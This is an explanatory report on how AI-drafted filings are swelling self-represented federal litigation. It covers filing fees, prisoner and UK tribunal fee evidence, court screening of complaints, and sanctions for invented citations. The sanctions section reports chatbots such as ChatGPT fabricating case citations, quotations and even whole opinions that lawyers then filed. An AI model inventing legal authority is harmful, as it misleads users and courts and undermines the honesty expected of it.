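The share of self-represented plaintiffs with a fee waiver fell from 42.3% before ChatGPT's release to 35.9% afterwards, according to Cohen-Sasson. If the fee were what kept people out of court, the share would have risen, because AI should mainly have brought in people who don't have to pay it.

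Combining those rates with Cohen-Sasson's quarterly filing counts gives a rough size for each group. Cases with waivers rose 31%, from about 1,760 a quarter to 2,310, while cases without them rose 72%, from about 2,400 to 4,120. Plaintiffs without waivers therefore account for about three-quarters of the increase.

Most of the new plaintiffs could probably afford the $405 filing fee but had been held back by the several thousand dollars a lawyer would charge, or by being unable to write a complaint themselves. This is some evidence against the idea that AI mainly helps the very poor, though fee-waiver cases also grew.

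The earlier rate is an average over more than fourteen years, so part of the fall may have come before ChatGPT. Stricter judges or growth in the types of case that attract better-off plaintiffs would also lower the rate. Among complaints written without a court form, 27.3% of the AI-flagged ones had a waiver, compared with 24.4% of the rest, but a difference that small could be due to chance.

On these figures, a higher filing fee would affect about two-thirds of self-represented plaintiffs. The other third, whose fees are waived, would be unaffected unless courts also became stricter about waivers.

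### Prisoners' fees after 1996

In the Prison Litigation Reform Act of 1996, Congress tried charging filing fees to people who had almost no money. Prisoners' lawsuits had risen sharply in the early 1990s, and Arbel quotes Senator Orrin Hatch's complaint that the courts were "overburdened by frivolous prisoner lawsuits".

Under the Act, a prisoner with a waiver still owes $350, according to the *Fee Schedule* of the U.S. District Court for the District of Montana, but can pay in instalments and can file even with no money. The first instalment is 20% of the prisoner's average monthly deposits or average monthly balance over the previous six months, whichever is greater. After that, the prison sends the court 20% of each month's income whenever the account holds more than $10. A prisoner who receives $50 a month and spends it would pay $10 a month for nearly three years.

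The U.S. Supreme Court held in *Bruce v. Samuels* (2016) that a prisoner who files several cases must pay the fee instalments for all of them at the same time. A prisoner who receives $50 a month would lose $30 of it after filing three cases. Each new lawsuit therefore costs a poor prisoner money, while a person outside prison who gets fee waivers can file any number for free.

After three dismissals, the "three strikes" rule takes away both the fee waiver and the instalments, so the prisoner must pay the whole fee at the start. In *Lomax v. Ortiz-Marquez* (2020), the Supreme Court held that a dismissal for failure to state a claim counts as a strike even if the prisoner may refile the case. A prisoner who has misunderstood the law three times can therefore lose the waiver, as can one who has made things up.

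The law professor Margo Schlanger found in *Inmate Litigation* (2003) that federal lawsuits by inmates fell by 43% in about five years while the incarcerated population grew by 23%, so the number of lawsuits per inmate fell by more than half.

Prisoners did worse in the cases that remained after the Act, though they should have done better if it had mainly removed weak cases. Schlanger and Giovanna Shay later reported that courts dismissed a larger share and that fewer settled. But this is a poor test of the fee, because the Act also capped what winning prisoners' lawyers could recover and required prisoners to finish the prison's internal complaints process before suing. A judge must dismiss even a strong claim if the prisoner missed a step in that process, so a higher dismissal rate doesn't show that the claims were bad. The Act shows that fees combined with other barriers can cut filings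 by half, but there is no sign that it improved the cases that remained.

### When employment tribunals began to charge

Employment tribunals in Britain are a cleaner test because they charged nothing until July 2013, when the government introduced one fee for filing a claim and another for a hearing. Together, the fees came to £390 for a simple claim, such as one for unpaid wages, and £1,200 for a claim of unfair dismissal or discrimination.

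Much of the evidence about the fees comes from *R (on the application of UNISON) (Appellant) v Lord Chancellor (Respondent)* (2017), the UK Supreme Court's judgment on a challenge by the trade union UNISON. Officials had modeled a 1% to 5% fall in claims for every £100 of fee. Even at 5%, a £1,200 fee would have deterred 60% of claims and a £390 fee about 20%. Claims actually fell by 66–70% and stayed down. In its own review, the government estimated that the improving economy would have reduced individual claims by only about 8%.

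The government had hoped that the fees would deter weak claims. In 2012/13, 11% of claims succeeded at a hearing and 7% failed, according to the Law Gazette. By the end of 2015, both figures were 6%. Claimants' success rate at hearings had therefore fallen from about 61% to 50%. The Lord Chancellor, the minister responsible for the fees, accepted that there was no basis to conclude that only stronger cases were going ahead.

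A free conciliation service complicates this comparison. From 2014, people had to contact Acas, the public body that runs the service, before making most claims. Employers who expected to lose may have settled at that stage, leaving tribunals with weaker cases. But some observers thought employers were refusing to negotiate until they saw whether the employee would pay the fee. The figures don't prove that the fees deterred more strong claims than weak ones, but they don't support the opposite view.

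Low-value claims fell the most. Among successful race discrimination claims, the share with awards below £3,000 fell from 34% to 8%, and the median award rose from £4,831 to £13,760.

Some arithmetic shows why a fee removes small claims more readily than weak ones. Let *V* be the value of the claim, *F* the fee, and *q* the chance that a losing employer actually pays. Tribunals could order the loser to repay the fee, and normally did. If a claimant cares only about money and no one settles, the claim is worth bringing when the chance of winning is above:

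**Break-even chance = F / (q × (V + F))**

Only about half of successful claimants received their full award, so suppose that *q* is 0.5. Someone owed £500 in wages would need an 88% chance of winning to justify a £390 fee, while someone with a £13,760 discrimination claim would need only a 16% chance to justify £1,200. The fees would therefore deter a worker with a 70% chance of winning £500 but not one with a 20% chance of winning £13,760. In a passage that Littleton Chambers quotes, the UK Supreme Court also considered a £390 fee for a £500 claim and concluded that no sensible person would pay it without being virtually certain of winning, recovering the fee and collecting the full award.

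The government had expected 77% of claimants to get a full or partial fee waiver, but by 2016 only about 29% did. A household with £3,000 in savings did not qualify, whatever its income. A redundancy payment could also disqualify a woman whose employer had illegally selected her for redundancy.

The Ministry of Justice's *Review of the introduction of fees in the Employment Tribunals* (2017) defended the fees. They were raising about £9 million a year, and more people were using conciliation. The review estimated that between 3,000 and 8,000 people had failed to settle and then didn't claim, saying they couldn't afford the fee. But it argued that some of them could perhaps have cut other spending, or hadn't known about waivers. It found "no conclusive evidence" that fees had prevented anyone from claiming.

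The UK Supreme Court rejected that reasoning in July 2017 and struck down the fees. It held that a fee is unlawful if it creates a real risk of effectively preventing people from getting justice. People must be able to afford the fee without giving up an acceptable standard of living. Even an affordable fee is unlawful if it makes claims pointless to bring, as with the £500 wage claim. The government also had not shown that the fees were the least intrusive way to meet its aims.

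### Higher fees

The argument for a higher fee is that it limits filings without anyone having to judge them, now that AI has made judging a complaint more work than writing one. Arbel thinks higher fees would almost certainly reduce filings, but calls them "a crude lever" because they exclude people who can't pay as well as people with bad cases.

Under the break-even formula, a higher filing fee deters small claims more than large ones. Suppose a man has a $1,500 claim against a credit bureau that would certainly pay if it lost. Federal courts ordinarily make the loser repay the filing fee. With a $411 fee, he needs a 22% chance of winning to justify suing, and with a $1,151 fee, he needs 43%. A person demanding $1 million needs only about a 0.1% chance even at the higher fee. People who demand enormous sums on hopeless theories are among those courts would most like to deter, but the higher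 fee would hardly affect their decision to sue.

Arbel argues that poor people can't rely on borrowing the fee and repaying it out of their winnings, because they often can't get credit and even a strong case can lose, leaving them in debt. A fee that rises with the amount claimed would be fairer to people with small claims and would discourage absurd demands. English county courts charge fees this way, and a parliamentary committee suggested it as one option for employment tribunals. But many federal plaintiffs want something other than money, such as a decision on an immigration application, and a court would have to assign that a dollar value to set the fee.

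The U.S. Constitution offers weaker protection against fees than the British judgment does. In *Boddie v. Connecticut* (1971), the U.S. Supreme Court held that a state could not refuse a divorce to people too poor to pay the court costs. Two years later it upheld a $50 bankruptcy fee in *United States v. Kras* and a $25 fee for appealing a cut in welfare benefits in *Ortwein v. Schwab*. The Court treated divorce differently because marriage is a fundamental interest and only a court can end it. A moderate increase in federal fees for most civil cases would therefore probably survive a constitutional challenge, especially if waivers remained. Increases in state courts might be harder to defend, since many state constitutions guarantee access to the courts.

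### Fees for each motion

The filing fee covers a whole case, so raising it would do little about the growing number of filings within each case. A charge for each motion would address that growth, and some courts already have one. In Michigan, Gratiot County's *Civil Division Filing Fees* lists $20 for any request for an order in a civil case. Bankruptcy courts charge $221 for certain motions, such as one to lift the freeze on collecting debts, though mostly creditors file those. Immigration courts also charge for motions, and AILA's *EOIR Final Rule on Inflation Adjustments for FY2027 EOIR Fees* (2026) reports increases of $20 to $50 for forms and motions starting in October 2026.

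A fee of even $20 per motion would make someone using a chatbot think before filing a tenth one. The fee would also apply to lawyers, whose cases probably produced most of the recent growth in docket entries. Individual federal district courts can't introduce such a fee, but the Judicial Conference could prescribe one for all of them.

One problem with motion fees is that litigants don't fully control how many motions they need to file. A company could run up a plaintiff's costs by refusing to hand over documents, because the plaintiff would have to file a motion to get them. Defendants would also have to pay, although they didn't choose to be in court. The UK Supreme Court objected to the higher tribunal fee partly because it penalized people for having complex claims, and motion fees would do the same. Giving each side a few free motions, and refunding the fee when the judge grants a motion,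 would reduce these problems. Waivers are harder to deal with, because if they covered motion fees, about a third of self-represented plaintiffs could keep filing for free, but if they didn't, a poor person could start a case and then be unable to afford to continue it.

### Refundable fees

A refundable fee is meant to charge people according to the strength of their case, which a flat fee cannot do. Suppose a court took a $1,000 deposit and returned it if the complaint survived a motion to dismiss. A plaintiff whose complaint had a 90% chance of surviving would face an expected cost of $100, and one whose complaint had a 5% chance would face $950.

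The tribunal fees were partly refundable in practice, because a winner could usually get an order for the employer to repay them. Claims still collapsed, partly because many employers never paid. A court could fix that by holding the deposit and returning it directly. But the UK Supreme Court also pointed out that people without legal training can't easily predict whether they will win, and that the right to go to court includes the right to bring an arguable case and lose. The refund would therefore have to depend on a condition that is easier to meet than winning. In Shah and Levy's data, plaintiffs without lawyers clearly won fewer than 1% of the cases resolved within 180 days and settled about a fifth.

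A chatbot that tells people their case is strong would weaken the deterrent further, since someone who expects a refund won't count the deposit as a cost. Plaintiffs would still need $1,000 on the day they file, so the court would need to waive or reduce the deposit for poor people. Letting them pay in instalments, as prisoners do, would keep some price on each case, but they would be paying for months before learning whether they would get the money back. The court should not keep the deposits it refuses to return, because judges would then be raising money for their own court each time they dismissed a case.

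## Early screening and dismissal

Once a plaintiff has paid the filing fee or asked for a waiver, someone at the court has to read the complaint. Courts have the clearest power to dismiss a case at this stage when the plaintiff has asked for a waiver, but plaintiffs without waivers account for about three-quarters of the recent growth in self-represented cases. Federal courts still close self-represented cases about as quickly as they did before AI. How much extra work that takes is much less certain, because courts seem not to have published figures on the hours staff spend on each complaint.

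### Which complaints a court can screen

The fee-waiver statute is meant to let poor people into court while stopping "frivolous, malicious, or repetitive lawsuits", according to a precedent that the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Wisconsin quoted in a 2024 screening order. Someone who pays nothing to file has less reason to refrain from filing such a suit, so the court reads the complaint early to catch it.

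| Who is suing | Problem with the complaint | What the court can do before the defendant responds |
|---|---|---|
| Anyone with a fee waiver | Frivolous, malicious, states no claim, or seeks money from an immune defendant | Must dismiss |
| A prisoner suing a government body or official, even if the fee is paid | The same | Must dismiss |
| Anyone else who has paid | The court has no jurisdiction | Must dismiss |
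| Anyone else who has paid | Frivolous | Can dismiss |
| Anyone else who has paid | States no claim | Depends on the court, often only after a warning |
| Anyone | Too long or too confused to answer | Can dismiss, usually with a chance to rewrite |

No general statute tells courts to screen complaints from paying plaintiffs who aren't in prison, but Rule 12 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure requires a judge to dismiss a case as soon as it is clear that the court lacks jurisdiction. The U.S. Supreme Court also remarked in *Mallard v. U.S. District Court* (1989) that there was "little doubt" courts could dismiss frivolous cases even without a statute authorizing it. It is harder for a judge to dismiss a case for failure to state a claim without a motion from the defendant, who normally makes that argument. The federal appeals court for the Sixth Circuit, for example, held in *Tingler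 v. Marshall* (1983) that the judge must first warn the plaintiff and allow a chance to amend.

If the man with the wrong debt on his credit report pays the filing fee and alleges that the bureau controls his thoughts by radio, a judge can dismiss the case immediately. Many judges would wait for the bureau to file a motion to dismiss if he alleged only that its staff were rude to him.

Most of the new plaintiffs don't have fee waivers, so the screening that Congress requires has grown much more slowly than self-represented litigation as a whole. In many cases without a waiver, the defendant has to hire a lawyer before anyone tests the complaint.

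### Who reads it

The clerk's office receives the complaint and every later motion and records them on the docket. The first lawyer to read the complaint is often a staff attorney or "pro se law clerk", whom the court employs to work on self-represented cases. According to U.S. Courts' *Pro Se Law Clerks* (2011), these jobs began with a 1975 pilot program after a large increase in prisoners' petitions. Pro se law clerks later took on other self-represented cases.

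One court's job advertisement, *Pro Se Staff Attorney* on federalgovernmentjobs.us, lists the duties as screening new cases, drafting orders for a judge to sign and monitoring the cases that continue. The court usually considers the waiver request and the complaint together, as a judge of the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Wisconsin did in the *Screening Order* for a 2025 case.

In many districts the complaint goes to a magistrate judge, who needs a district judge's approval to end the case unless everyone has consented. According to the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota, a man named Menze sued Otter Tail County for the fourth time with essentially the same claims. Dismissing this fourth version of a failed case still took the time of the county's lawyers and two judges. The county moved to dismiss, and Menze asked for an injunction. The magistrate judge wrote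 a recommendation at least 19 pages long, concluding that the case was frivolous and that the court lacked jurisdiction, and Chief Judge Patrick Schiltz adopted it.

The jurisdictional problem was the *Rooker-Feldman* doctrine, which bars federal trial courts from hearing most challenges to state-court judgments. It often applies to people who lose a divorce or foreclosure case in state court and try again in federal court.

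When a plaintiff objects to a magistrate judge's recommendation, the district judge's workload depends partly on how specific the objection is. The judge can check the recommendation for clear error if the objection is general, but has to consider the disputed points afresh if it is specific, as happened in the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Meranelli v. Hylden* (2025). A person without legal training might once have written only that the recommendation was unfair. A chatbot can turn that complaint into a dozen numbered objections, so chatbots probably make fresh review more common.

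### Leave to amend

Judges usually let self-represented plaintiffs amend a deficient complaint unless it cannot be fixed. In October 2025, a federal judge in Arizona received a complaint, apparently written by ChatGPT, that listed statutes and legal authorities but alleged no facts. The judge granted the plaintiff a fee waiver and told him to write any amended complaint himself, without AI, as Mealey's reported in *Judge* (2025).

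The Arizona order at least requires the right thing, since only the plaintiff knows what happened. But it would be hard to enforce, because a judge can't tell whether someone has retyped a chatbot's advice.

A court can also order a plaintiff to rewrite a complaint because it is too long. Rule 8 requires a "short and plain statement" of the claim, and in 2011 Schiltz wrote that those words "mean what they say". The U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota quoted him in 2025 in the case of a plaintiff named Guertin, who had added dozens of side claims to an attack on a criminal prosecution. The court listed the breach of Rule 8 first among several problems with his complaint.

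Rule 8 is an attractive way to control AI-generated complaints because counting pages takes seconds. But a chatbot can cut a 200-page complaint to 20 pages in a minute, and the court must then read the shorter version.

Plaintiffs can amend a complaint once without permission, up to 21 days after the defendant files a motion to dismiss. A defendant may pay a lawyer to list the complaint's flaws, and the plaintiff may then paste the list into a chatbot and file a new version. The defendant then usually has to write a new motion. Amending helps a plaintiff with a real claim and a badly written complaint, but it also makes a hopeless case more expensive to end.

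### What counts as a plausible claim

*Twombly* and *Iqbal* set the test that judges apply to motions to dismiss and to most questions about whether a complaint states a claim. The judge first sets aside statements that are only legal conclusions, then assumes the remaining factual allegations are true and asks whether they make it plausible, and not just conceivable, that the defendant broke the law.

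In *Twombly*, consumers alleged that regional phone companies had agreed not to compete. The facts in the complaint showed that the companies hadn't competed, but each could have made that choice alone. In *Iqbal*, a Pakistani man detained after the September 11 attacks alleged that senior officials had approved his harsh treatment because of his religion and national origin. The Supreme Court set aside his statements about the officials' knowledge and intent because it considered them conclusions, and it found the rest too weak to suggest that the officials had discriminated.

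If the man suing the credit bureau writes that it "willfully failed to follow reasonable procedures to assure maximum possible accuracy", he is stating a conclusion, which counts for almost nothing even though it sounds like a lawyer's work. He would do better to write that he sent the bureau a letter on March 3 saying a certain account belonged to another man with the same name, that the bureau replied on April 10 that it had verified the account, and that a bank cited the account when it refused him a mortgage on May 2.

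A chatbot can write the first version from a one-line request. It can write the second only if the man supplies the dates and documents or the chatbot makes them up. Cohen-Sasson suggests this as one reason AI-flagged complaints look better than others but do no better in court. Another possible reason is that easier drafting brings in weaker cases.

Better drafting can still save a good claim from dismissal. Robyn Tarnofsky, who directed a legal clinic for self-represented litigants in Manhattan, told Law360 in *As DIY Litigants Crowd The Docket, Courts Step In To Help* that some complaints had survived a motion to dismiss because the clinic helped people write down a clear timeline. A chatbot that asked for a timeline before drafting could help in much the same way. The effect of AI on screening therefore depends a lot on whether people use it to organize facts or to add legal arguments.

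### Why polish makes screening slower

AI-flagged complaints tend to contain more legal citations. Among complaints written without a court form, Cohen-Sasson found a median of 6.01 citations per 1,000 words in flagged complaints, 4.40 in unflagged complaints filed after ChatGPT's release, and 3.98 in complaints filed before it. At those rates, a 5,000-word flagged complaint would contain about 30 citations, compared with about 20 before ChatGPT. Complaints don't need to cite cases, but a careful reader may feel obliged to check whether any cited case supports a claim.

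Polish also removes the quick signs of a weak complaint, such as handwriting, missing headings and rambling paragraphs. Those signs were unfair because people with good claims also write badly. Without them, though, a staff attorney has to look for the facts from the start. Experienced readers may learn new signs, such as a complaint that cites many statutes but gives no names or dates, as the Arizona complaint did, but they will have to read some of the complaint to notice them.

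Courts also have to repeat the work for each copy of a lawsuit. In February 2026, Anthony Mills sued the same defendant in at least six federal districts. In *Mills v. Bluth*, the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Missouri denied him a fee waiver and dismissed the complaint as frivolous and malicious, but that order didn't dispose of the cases in New Hampshire, New Mexico, Nevada, Ohio and Oklahoma, where each court had to open its own file.

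Screening a complaint does not limit the filings that follow. In *Brown v. Bank of America* (2025), in the U.S. District Court for the Western District of Missouri, the plaintiff filed 35 motions and 16 notices in the first month. A person could produce that many without a chatbot, but it would take far more effort.

Opponents also have to read these filings. In May 2025, a defendant in a Nevada civil rights case complained of an "inequity in effort" because the plaintiff's few clicks left everyone else searching the record for errors, according to Mealey's *Judge Finds More Likely Uses Of AI, Denies Reconsideration*.

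### Donald Sauve's two lawsuits

Donald Sauve's lawsuit in Minnesota changed once he had AI. Sauve, 69, sued his ex-wife, her lawyer and a state judge after a divorce. His first complaint was handwritten and asked for $275,000. The federal court dismissed it within a month for lack of jurisdiction, according to The Decoder's *The AI justice gap solution is slowly turning into an existential paperwork nightmare*, which draws on *New York Times* reporting.

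Three months later Sauve sued again, this time with help from ChatGPT and Claude. The new complaint was neatly typed, and he added 50 other filings, including a "Case Law Synthesis" of precedents that supposedly supported him. Court staff had to read each document, caption it and enter it on the public docket, as the technology site TechSpot also describes. Sauve's filings alone were more than twice the roughly 23 docket entries that an average self-represented case now generates in its first 180 days.

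Schiltz dismissed the second case in a 14-page ruling. He wrote that a plaintiff can't unload hundreds of pages on a court and expect it to "sift through them to find facts or arguments". He also ordered that any further filings from Sauve be "shredded without any additional notice".

AI made the second lawsuit much more work for the court without changing the result. Assuming half an hour per document, the complaint and its 50 additions would have taken about 25 hours to read before anyone began the ruling. The shredding order limits how much of the court's time Sauve can take up from now on, but the court had to do all that reading before it could justify the order.

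Schiltz told the *New York Times* that he considers the trend "an existential threat to the federal courts". He has good reason to worry, because filings at his court rose sharply in 2025. Sauve, who was living in his car, said he planned to use AI to produce filings good enough for the Supreme Court. But Sauve's case is extreme and can't show how common such cases are.

### How long cases take

If courts were failing to keep up, cases should take longer. Shah and Levy tested this by measuring how many self-represented cases closed within 180 days:

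**Share closed in time = cases closed within 180 days of filing / all cases filed**

They counted only cases filed at least 180 days before their data ended on December 31, 2025. Without that restriction, recent cases would look misleadingly fast because the slow ones wouldn't have finished yet.

The share fell during the pandemic, recovered after mid-2021, and has since stayed within its 2015–2019 range. The results were similar at 90 and 365 days, and for cases with lawyers. The queue hasn't visibly lengthened so far, although Levy told 404 Media, in *People Using AI to Represent Themselves in Court Are Clogging the System*, that AI may lengthen it while giving more people access to the courts.

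The 365-day result offers limited reassurance because it includes only cases filed by the end of 2024. Docket activity rose most sharply in 2025, so a slowdown among cases that last a year or more would not have appeared yet.

The share of cases closed within 180 days could also stay flat because two changes cancel out. Weak new cases should be quick to dismiss, which would raise the share, while overworked courts would take longer, which would lower it. Suppose a court used to get 100 cases and closed 40 of them in time. It now gets 80 more, including 48 weak enough to close in time at its old pace. At that pace, it should close 88 of the 180 cases, or 49%. If it still closes only 40%, or 72 cases, then 16 cases have been delayed even though the share is unchanged.

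### Cases that end before an answer

Some evidence suggests that AI-written complaints end sooner. Among finished cases in Cohen-Sasson's sample that began without a court form, 47.8% of the AI-flagged ones ended before the defendant answered, compared with 39.0% of the others. Courts also dismissed the flagged cases more often, but the gap in timing remained among dismissed cases alone. Of those, 60.9% of the flagged cases ended before an answer, compared with 53.9% of the others.

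The 47.8% figure covers more than the cases that court staff caught by screening. Defendants normally file a motion to dismiss before they answer, so it also includes cases in which the defendant paid a lawyer to write one. The category can include both a case that a staff attorney stopped in a week and one that a company fought for five months.

The gap is probably also too large, because Cohen-Sasson compared only finished cases, and AI-flagged complaints are more common in recent quarters. If half of all cases ended after three months, before an answer, and the other half after eighteen months, then half of the finished cases filed two years ago would have ended early, compared with all of the finished cases filed six months ago. A group of newer cases would therefore look quicker to end even if AI made no difference.

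Even taken at face value, the gap is too small to hide much of a slowdown. The flagged complaints were 406 of the 2,317 finished cases (17.5%), so an extra 8.75 percentage points among them would raise the early share for the whole group by about 1.5 points. If weak new cases are hiding delays elsewhere, many of them must be cases the AI measure didn't flag.

### Whether screening is holding

The optimistic reading is that court gatekeeping works. Cases take no longer than they used to, with or without lawyers, and complaints flagged as AI-generated seem to end early.

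But courts now have to do much more work to get the same result. According to Shah and Levy, the number of self-represented cases that closed within 180 days roughly doubled, from about 2,000 a quarter before AI to over 4,000 by the second quarter of 2025. Of these, the number dismissed by judges rose from about 1,200 to over 2,500. Somebody had to draft an order for each dismissal, and the number of district judgeships didn't change. Case duration wouldn't reflect this extra work, because it measures how long a case is open and not how many hours people spend on it.

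The better measure would be staff time. The Federal Judicial Center's *Assistance to Pro Se Litigants in U.S. District Courts* (2011) surveyed clerks of court about how many employees had substantial responsibility for these cases, but that was long before ChatGPT. The courts also use "case weights", which estimate how much of a judge's time each type of case takes relative to others. Krafka and Lombard calculated them in *2003-2004 District Court Case-Weighting Study* (2005) from the events in a typical case and the time each takes. The weights don't include staff attorneys' time, and if AI adds events to civil rights cases, the old weights will also understate judges' work until someone recalculates them.

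Federal courts had 18,280 more self-represented cases in fiscal 2025 than their pre-AI average. If a staff attorney works 1,800 hours a year and spends two hours on each complaint, screening the extra cases would take about 20 more attorneys nationwide. At ten hours each, it would take about 100, or roughly one per district. Congress would have to fund these positions, but it wouldn't need to create new judgeships.

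Initial screening alone probably won't overwhelm the courts. More of the work comes from cases like Sauve's, in which the filings keep coming, and from complaints that survive screening and need rulings from a judge. That workload grows with the number of papers in each case, and although extra staff attorneys can draft rulings, a judge still has to issue them.

The evidence supports the view that staff are absorbing the load more than the view that little has changed, but it doesn't show how they are doing it. They may be working longer hours, or the courts may have had spare capacity. They may also be spending less time on each complaint, which would keep durations steady but harm people with good claims and badly organized facts. A wrongly dismissed case closes just as quickly as a rightly dismissed one, and many self-represented plaintiffs won't know they had grounds to appeal.

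## Sanctions for frivolous filings and invented citations

A plaintiff whose complaint fails at screening usually loses only the case, so a court that wants to penalize the author of a bad filing has to impose a sanction. Most recent sanctions involving AI punish invented citations, which are references to cases, or quotations from them, that don't exist. Judges have much more leverage over lawyers who file these, because lawyers have an income and a license to lose, than over litigants who have neither. Courts also seldom sanction a filing that cites real law in support of a hopeless case.

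### The powers and whom they cover

| Power | Who can face it | What the court has to find | What it can order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule 11 | Anyone who signs a filing, and sometimes a client | No reasonable inquiry into the facts or law, or an improper purpose | A fine, the opponent's legal fees, or a non-monetary order |
| 28 U.S.C. § 1927 | Lawyers, as most courts read it | The lawyer dragged out the case unreasonably and vexatiously | The extra costs and fees, from the lawyer's own pocket |
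| Appellate Rule 38 | People who bring appeals, and their lawyers | The appeal is frivolous | Damages and up to double costs |
| Inherent power | Anyone in the case | Bad faith | Almost anything, including dismissal |
| Professional discipline | Lawyers | A breach of professional rules | Anything from a reprimand to the loss of the license |
| Ordinary costs order (England and Wales) | The losing side | Usually only that it lost | Much of the winner's legal costs |

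Under Rule 11, a party seeking sanctions must send the motion to the other side and wait 21 days before filing it. Suppose the man suing the credit bureau cites six invented cases, and the bureau's lawyers find them and send him a motion. If he withdraws his filing within 21 days, they can't file the motion, and he owes nothing under Rule 11 for the hours they spent. The waiting period saves the judge some work, but the bureau still has to pay its lawyers.

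Judges can also act without a motion, and then the waiting period doesn't apply. The judge issues an order to show cause, which requires the person to explain why they shouldn't be sanctioned. The judge can then impose a fine under Rule 11 but can't award the opponent's legal fees.

Section 1927 covers only a lawyer who "multiplies the proceedings", and filing a complaint is not enough for that, according to Casemine's commentary on a January 2026 ruling by the federal appeals court for the Fifth Circuit. In that case, Robert Fletcher, who said someone had stolen his identity to open a car finance account, sued a lender and the credit bureau Experian. The trial judge found that his lawyer had done almost no investigation before suing, and ordered the lawyer and his firm to pay the lender about $20,000 under Rule 11 and Experian about $13,000 under Section 1927. The Fifth Circuit threw out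 both awards, partly because the lawyer needed a better chance to defend his research, as Chief Judge Elrod (2026) recounts in *Fletcher v. Experian Information Solutions*. The Fifth Circuit (2026) also noted that Rule 11 sometimes allows sanctions against clients, but Fletcher had received no warning that he might face one.

Inherent power is the court's broadest sanctioning tool. Judge Bush (2026), in *Whiting v. City of Athens*, used it to sanction two Tennessee lawyers whose briefs contained more than two dozen fake citations and misstatements of fact, because the judges wanted to impose fines and Rule 38 allows only costs and fees. They first had to find that the appeal was at least partly meritless, that the lawyers knew or should have known it, and that they had an improper motive. Bush also held that an appeal can be frivolous because of how a lawyer argues it, even if a better argument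 might have won, so a lawyer with a decent case can still be sanctioned for inventing authority.

### Seven steps to a $2,500 fine

Fletcher's appeal produced a second sanctions dispute, this time over a reply brief by another lawyer at the firm, Heather Hersh. Elrod describes what the court did:

1. It checked the brief against its sources and found 16 invented quotations and five other serious misstatements of law or fact.
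2. It wrote an order listing all 21 and asking Hersh how she had verified them.
3. It read her answer, which was that she had relied on publicly available versions of the cases. The judges did not believe it.
4. It wrote more questions, including whether she had used AI.
5. It read her second answer, in which she admitted using AI but said it had only helped to organize the brief.
6. It searched the legal databases she had named for summaries containing the false quotations, and found none.
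7. It wrote a ruling that rejected her account point by point and ordered her to pay $2,500.

All seven steps took court time, in addition to the time spent deciding the appeal. The court imposed the sanction exactly two months after the first order. If judges and clerks spent an assumed 40 hours on the sanction, the fine works out to $62.50 an hour. A candid answer at the third step would have made the next three unnecessary, and the court indicated that such an answer would probably have reduced the penalty too.

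The lawyers in *Whiting* were even less helpful. When the court ordered them to provide copies of every authority they had cited, with the quotations highlighted, they replied that the order was void because no judge had signed it. The court had to rule on that objection and three others.

Often the opponent does the first step instead, which shifts the work without removing it. The work can be quick if the cited case doesn't exist. *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records* (Hicks, 2026) reports that the nonprofit Free Law Project offers a free tool that looks up one citation at a time, and a version for developers that checks a whole brief against more than 18 million citations. Neither can determine whether a real case supports the point it is cited for, so a person still has to read the case.

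### How many cases, and whose

*Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026) reported that Damien Charlotin's database, *AI Hallucination Cases*, listed 2,334 decisions worldwide by November 23, 2026. The Stanford researchers used this database for their benchmark. It excludes bare accusations but includes a few decisions in which the use of AI remained unconfirmed. It can't count fakes that nobody caught, and an entry may record only a warning.

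Vaquill, a legal data company, counted the database's American entries on October 12, 2026, and its count is the latest available that separates lawyers from self-represented litigants. Of 1,492 decisions, 885 (59%) involved self-represented litigants and 587 (39%) involved lawyers. Self-represented litigants are heavily overrepresented, since they were in about 17% of non-prisoner federal civil cases in fiscal 2025. The comparison is inexact because the database also covers state courts, where more people go without lawyers.

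These numbers are small compared with the number of lawsuits. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) counted about 720 federal decisions in the database by June. That total covers three years and includes lawyers' cases, yet it equals less than 2% of the self-represented cases filed in federal court in fiscal 2025 alone. Charlotin told Robert that he doesn't think there are many cases, all things considered. Courts probably miss a lot of invented citations, but the count doesn't support the idea that sanctions now affect a large share of AI-assisted litigation.

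Pfefferkorn's Stanford study, *Who's Submitting AI-Tainted Filings in Court?*, examined 114 American cases from June 2023 to early October 2025, involving 129 law firms and government offices. Half of these were solo practices, and another 40% were firms with 2 to 25 lawyers. The plaintiff's side was responsible for the filings in 56% of the cases and the defendant's in 31%. Only 34 of the decisions identified the AI tool, and 18 of those involved ChatGPT.

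The study did not account for how many filings these firms make, so we can't tell from it how often small firms make this mistake. Large firms have staff to check citations, but they may also be better at correcting a mistake before a judge writes about it. Pfefferkorn also found five lawyers who appeared in more than one case, including one who appeared in four within 30 days. This seems to suggest that reprimands are a weak deterrent, though some of those briefs may have been already under way before the first reprimand.

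### What lawyers have had to pay

The first well-known penalty came in June 2023 in *Mata v. Avianca*, a personal injury suit against an airline. Two New York lawyers had cited at least six cases that ChatGPT had made up. When the court asked for copies, they supplied opinions that ChatGPT had also written. The judge fined the lawyers and their firm $5,000, according to Charlotin, and made them write to each judge whose name appeared on a fake opinion. Many later judges have likewise punished the cover-up more than the original mistake.

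The English High Court considered two cases of invented citations together in *Ayinde* (2025). In the first, a barrister had cited five nonexistent cases in a housing claim against a London council, and a judge had already ordered her and the solicitors to pay £2,000 each. In the second, a solicitor had relied on his client's own legal research, and 18 of the 45 cited authorities did not exist. The High Court referred the lawyers to their regulators and warned that such conduct could amount to contempt of court and, in the worst cases, a crime.

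The ruling did not end the problem. The barrister Lee's *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker* (2026) listed 100 confirmed or suspected British cases by late October 2026. Bot Mutiny's *England and Wales Courts* (2026) reports that the Bureau of Investigative Journalism found at least 25 affected cases in England and Wales that year. The Bureau also counted AI-written witness statements, so the two totals measure different things. In one of the 25, a barrister in a £16 million dispute between Nigerian oil companies relied on a ruling that a senior judge had never given.

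The largest American penalty on a lawyer in Vaquill's count is $110,204.38, in *Couvrette v. Wisnovsky*, a family dispute over an Oregon winery. Joanne Couvrette sued her brothers for $12 million, and her lawyers filed three briefs with 15 references to nonexistent cases and eight invented quotations. After the brothers' lawyers noticed, her lead lawyer removed the fakes and refiled without admitting what had happened. ABA Journal's *Federal judge hands down $110K penalty against 2 lawyers for AI errors* reports that the judge called this an attempted cover-up and dismissed the case for good. The judge also thought Couvrette herself had probably used AI to draft the briefs.

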